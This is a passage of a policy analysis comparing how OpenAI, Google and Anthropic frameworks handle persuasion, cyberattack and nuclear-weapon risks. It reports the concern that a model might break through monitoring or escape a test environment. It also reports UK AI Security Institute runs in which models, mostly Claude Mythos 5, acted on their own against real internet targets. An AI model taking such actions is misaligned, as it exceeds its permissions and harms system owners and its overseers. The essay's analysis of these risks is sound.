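Covert persuasion could matter even if it had only a small effect on each person. If a campaign gets one voter in 20 to talk to an openly persuasive chatbot, and those voters move by 20 percentage points, average opinion across the electorate moves by 1 point. A popular assistant that covertly moved every voter by 1 point would have the same total effect.

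Even a large effect in an experiment would not show that persuasion can cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. To cause that much harm, an attacker would have to reach a very large number of people and keep them persuaded while opponents used similar tools to argue back. The change in opinion would then have to alter a decision, such as the result of an election, and that decision would have to cause the damage. An experiment that changes volunteers' opinions about economic policy provides evidence about persuasion but not about the later steps.

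A small effect would not show that persuasion is safe either, because one chatbot's effect on opinions about one policy would be weak evidence of what a government could achieve if it controlled most of the assistants its citizens used.

Still, researchers can measure persuasion directly by testing a model on volunteers before its release. In that respect, persuasion is easier to test than biological weapons, for which companies have to rely on indirect evidence.

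### Cyberattack

OpenAI defines its cybersecurity thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the number of attacks, for example by running complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI made the part about unknown flaws easier to meet in 2025, as the 2023 version required a model to find them across all software projects.

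OpenAI also tracks this ability because a model that had it and could act on its own for long periods might break through OpenAI's monitoring or escape from a restricted test environment. The company would then struggle to detect any other danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misaligned models. Its author was "moderately worried" about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity.

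A model reaches Google's threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. An outside tester could check whether a model meets OpenAI's description by asking it to break into well-defended systems. To apply Google's description, the tester would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

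Anthropic gives no specific reason in RSP 3.4 for having no threshold for cyberattack. The closest it comes to an explanation is in its February 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic lists what it considers when it decides which threats to prioritise:

- how much damage the threat could do, combined with how likely that damage is
- whether AI clearly adds to the risk created by other technologies and background conditions
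- whether the scenario is believable in the light of history, with lower priority for attacks that have been rare or less damaging unless AI is likely to change the pattern
- other factors, including how hard it would be to get early warning and respond, and whether work on this threat would help with others

Anthropic also explains in the Risk Report why it keeps the list short. It expects to develop more robust safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin" across the whole range of AI risks, including child safety, political bias and self-harm. It applies the same argument to legal requirements in the RSP. It leaves some subjects to other research, including cyberattack, which it assigns to its threat intelligence work.

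The strongest argument against a cyber threshold is probably that cyberattacks give early warning, though Anthropic does not say so. Suppose a major cyberattack has a one in 20 chance of happening and would cost $300 billion, while an epidemic has a one in 1,000 chance and would cost $15 trillion. The expected damage is $15 billion in both cases. But cyberattackers try smaller versions of their methods every day, and defenders can learn from these attempts, while a group developing a pathogen may give no warning until people fall ill.

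Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives this reasoning some support. The company describes misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations. Only one case involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and that was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. In the cyber cases, Anthropic could therefore study how attackers used its less capable models before it had to deal with similar misuse of the strongest ones.

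In its 2026 proposal for federal legislation, however, Anthropic treats offensive cyber operations as one of four severe risks. That would be hard to reconcile with an argument that cyberattack is too minor for the RSP. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August 2026 edition, calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice. The argument is in his words and is not an explanation from the company.

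Anthropic does deal with cyberattack in practice, mostly without an RSP threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security practitioner's blog ai.rud.is, cyberattack had no chapter or rating in the August report but caused more of its changes than anything else. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten of the runs, AI models acted on their own against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which the institute was running without the normal safeguards. Mainly because of this, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

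Hacking therefore affected an RSP assessment through the threshold for misaligned AI, which covers a model that sabotages or attacks on its own but not one that follows a criminal's instructions. For ordinary misuse, Anthropic relied on controlling access. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited participants in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. The public received Fable 5, which has the same weights but blocks more requests.

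The companies' conduct is thus more similar than their lists. Both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability. Only OpenAI had published a description of the ability that would require restrictions, so outsiders could ask whether it had applied its own rule. Anthropic may have been just as careful with Mythos 5, but nobody could compare its decision with an RSP threshold.

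### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a severe risk that OpenAI does not track. The 2023 framework grouped them with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons as a Tracked Category but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a Research Category, without arguing that a nuclear explosion would be less serious. It judged nuclear risks likely to be much more severe than radiological ones, so it said it would prioritize them in its research.

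OpenAI's explanation combines two points that relate to different criteria. The first is that much of the expertise needed to make a nuclear weapon work is classified, although basic design information is public. A company without access to the classified information cannot write a complete test or tell whether a model's answer is right. If a model proposed a change to a weapon design, an evaluator without clearance might not know whether it had solved a real problem or invented a plausible mistake. This makes it hard for the risk to meet the requirement that it be measurable.

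Building a nuclear weapon also requires more than knowledge. Its builders need fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), specialised equipment and a working design for the explosive parts. A chatbot cannot supply the material, which affects whether there is a plausible path from a model's help to a nuclear attack, at least by a small group. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that biological and chemical threats had less onerous material requirements.

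Physical barriers are a better reason than secrecy for giving nuclear weapons less attention. If a group cannot get nuclear material, a model that answers its physics questions adds little danger. Secrecy only prevents OpenAI from measuring the danger. If OpenAI excludes risks because it cannot measure them, it may leave out the ones it knows least about.

OpenAI partly avoids this problem by continuing to study nuclear risks. It trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, tests those refusals, and plans to consult the US government on how to assess the danger. Besides design, the Research Category covers a model that could help someone gain access to a nuclear threat without detection, which might mean helping a buyer hide purchases of controlled equipment. Physical barriers offer less reassurance against that kind of help, because it is meant to get around them.

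Google keeps nuclear weapons under the same threshold as chemical, biological and radiological ones. That threshold concerns a model's help to people with low to medium resources. The framework does not explain how Google would test the nuclear part without classified information. People with so few resources are among the least likely to obtain fissile material, so models may usually reach the threshold through biological or chemical ability.

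Anthropic's current thresholds omit nuclear weapons, and the RSP does not explain why. The criteria in Anthropic's February Risk Report could support the omission, since no small group has ever carried out a nuclear attack and AI cannot remove the physical barriers to one. But Anthropic kept novel chemical and biological weapons on its list even though it called that threat "inherently uncertain", so uncertainty alone does not disqualify a risk.

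### The five criteria applied

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to all three risks. "Stated" marks OpenAI's own position, and "Inferred" marks a judgement OpenAI has not confirmed, based on the public evidence. For cyberattack, OpenAI has not published a separate finding on each criterion, but its position follows from its rule that a Tracked Category must meet all five.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Cyberattack | Nuclear weapons |
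|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Inferred: disputed, since a change of opinion must still lead to deaths or losses | Stated: met | Inferred: doubtful for small groups because of physical barriers |
| Measurable | Inferred: partly met, since experiments can measure persuasion but may not track severe harm | Stated: met | Stated: OpenAI cannot fully study it outside a classified setting |
| Severe | Stated: OpenAI refers to its definition of severe harm. Inferred: this may be the criterion it thinks persuasion fails | Stated: met | Stated: the risk could cause severe harm |
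| Net new | Inferred: met, because of lower cost and larger scale | Stated: met | Inferred: met if a model helped a group that could not otherwise obtain a weapon |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Inferred: depends on the scenario | Stated: met | Inferred: met |

The criteria explain the treatment of nuclear weapons fairly well. OpenAI gave reasons that correspond to particular criteria, and someone who accepts those reasons would probably classify nuclear weapons the same way. The criteria explain the treatment of persuasion less well, because reasonable people could disagree about whether persuasion meets several of them.

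Whether persuasion meets the criteria depends on the scenario. If AI-written rumours convinced depositors that several large banks were about to fail, people would feel the harm within hours, and the losses might be enormous. If the same tools slowly reduced trust in newspapers, the harm would be neither immediate nor clearly irreversible. Swaying an election falls between these cases, because voters would feel some effects only later and might be able to reverse them at the next vote.

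OpenAI's wording on severity requires only one plausible threat model within the capability area. Under this rule, OpenAI tracks cyberattack because of the worst attacks that a capable model might make possible, even though most attacks do far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage and victims can often restore their systems from backups. If OpenAI also judged persuasion by its worst plausible case, it should at least have addressed the bank run. If it judged persuasion by ordinary propaganda campaigns, it applied a stricter test than it used for cyberattack. OpenAI has not published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to tell which it did.

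The companies could agree on everything known about persuasion and still disagree about whether to include it in their frameworks, because their criteria differ. Google agrees that manipulation works slowly and that social defences can help, but it does not require a risk to be instantaneous or irremediable. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimum abilities needed, so a slow harm can qualify.

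### Evidence that would settle the disputed entries

OpenAI could resolve part of the dispute over persuasion by naming the criterion that persuasion fails and publishing the scenarios it considered. Researchers would still need to test whether experimental results hold in real campaigns. They could rank five models by how well each persuades volunteers, then check whether the ranking stays the same in real fundraising campaigns where rival groups can respond. If it did, developers would have good evidence that a test before release can predict persuasion outside the laboratory. If the rival groups' messages cancelled most of the models' effect, the path from persuasion to severe harm would look much less plausible.

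Anthropic could use its Risk Report to publish its assessment of cyberattack against the four considerations, including a rough estimate of expected damage. The most useful evidence would be how quickly defenders respond to new AI-assisted methods. Anthropic has good reason to rely on threat intelligence if defenders usually contain a method after it has hit a few organisations. If a single new method can disable thousands of organisations before anyone repairs the flaw, the case for a threshold is much stronger, because early warning is not protecting them.

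Testing whether a model helps with nuclear weapons requires people with security clearance. A government laboratory could have cleared specialists measure a model's help with weapon design and, separately, with obtaining controlled material or equipment undetected. It could keep the questions and answers secret and publish only whether the help was significant. If it found significant help with procurement, OpenAI could no longer cite physical barriers to justify keeping nuclear weapons off its tracked list. If it found none, OpenAI would have a much better reason for its current classification than being unable to run the test itself.
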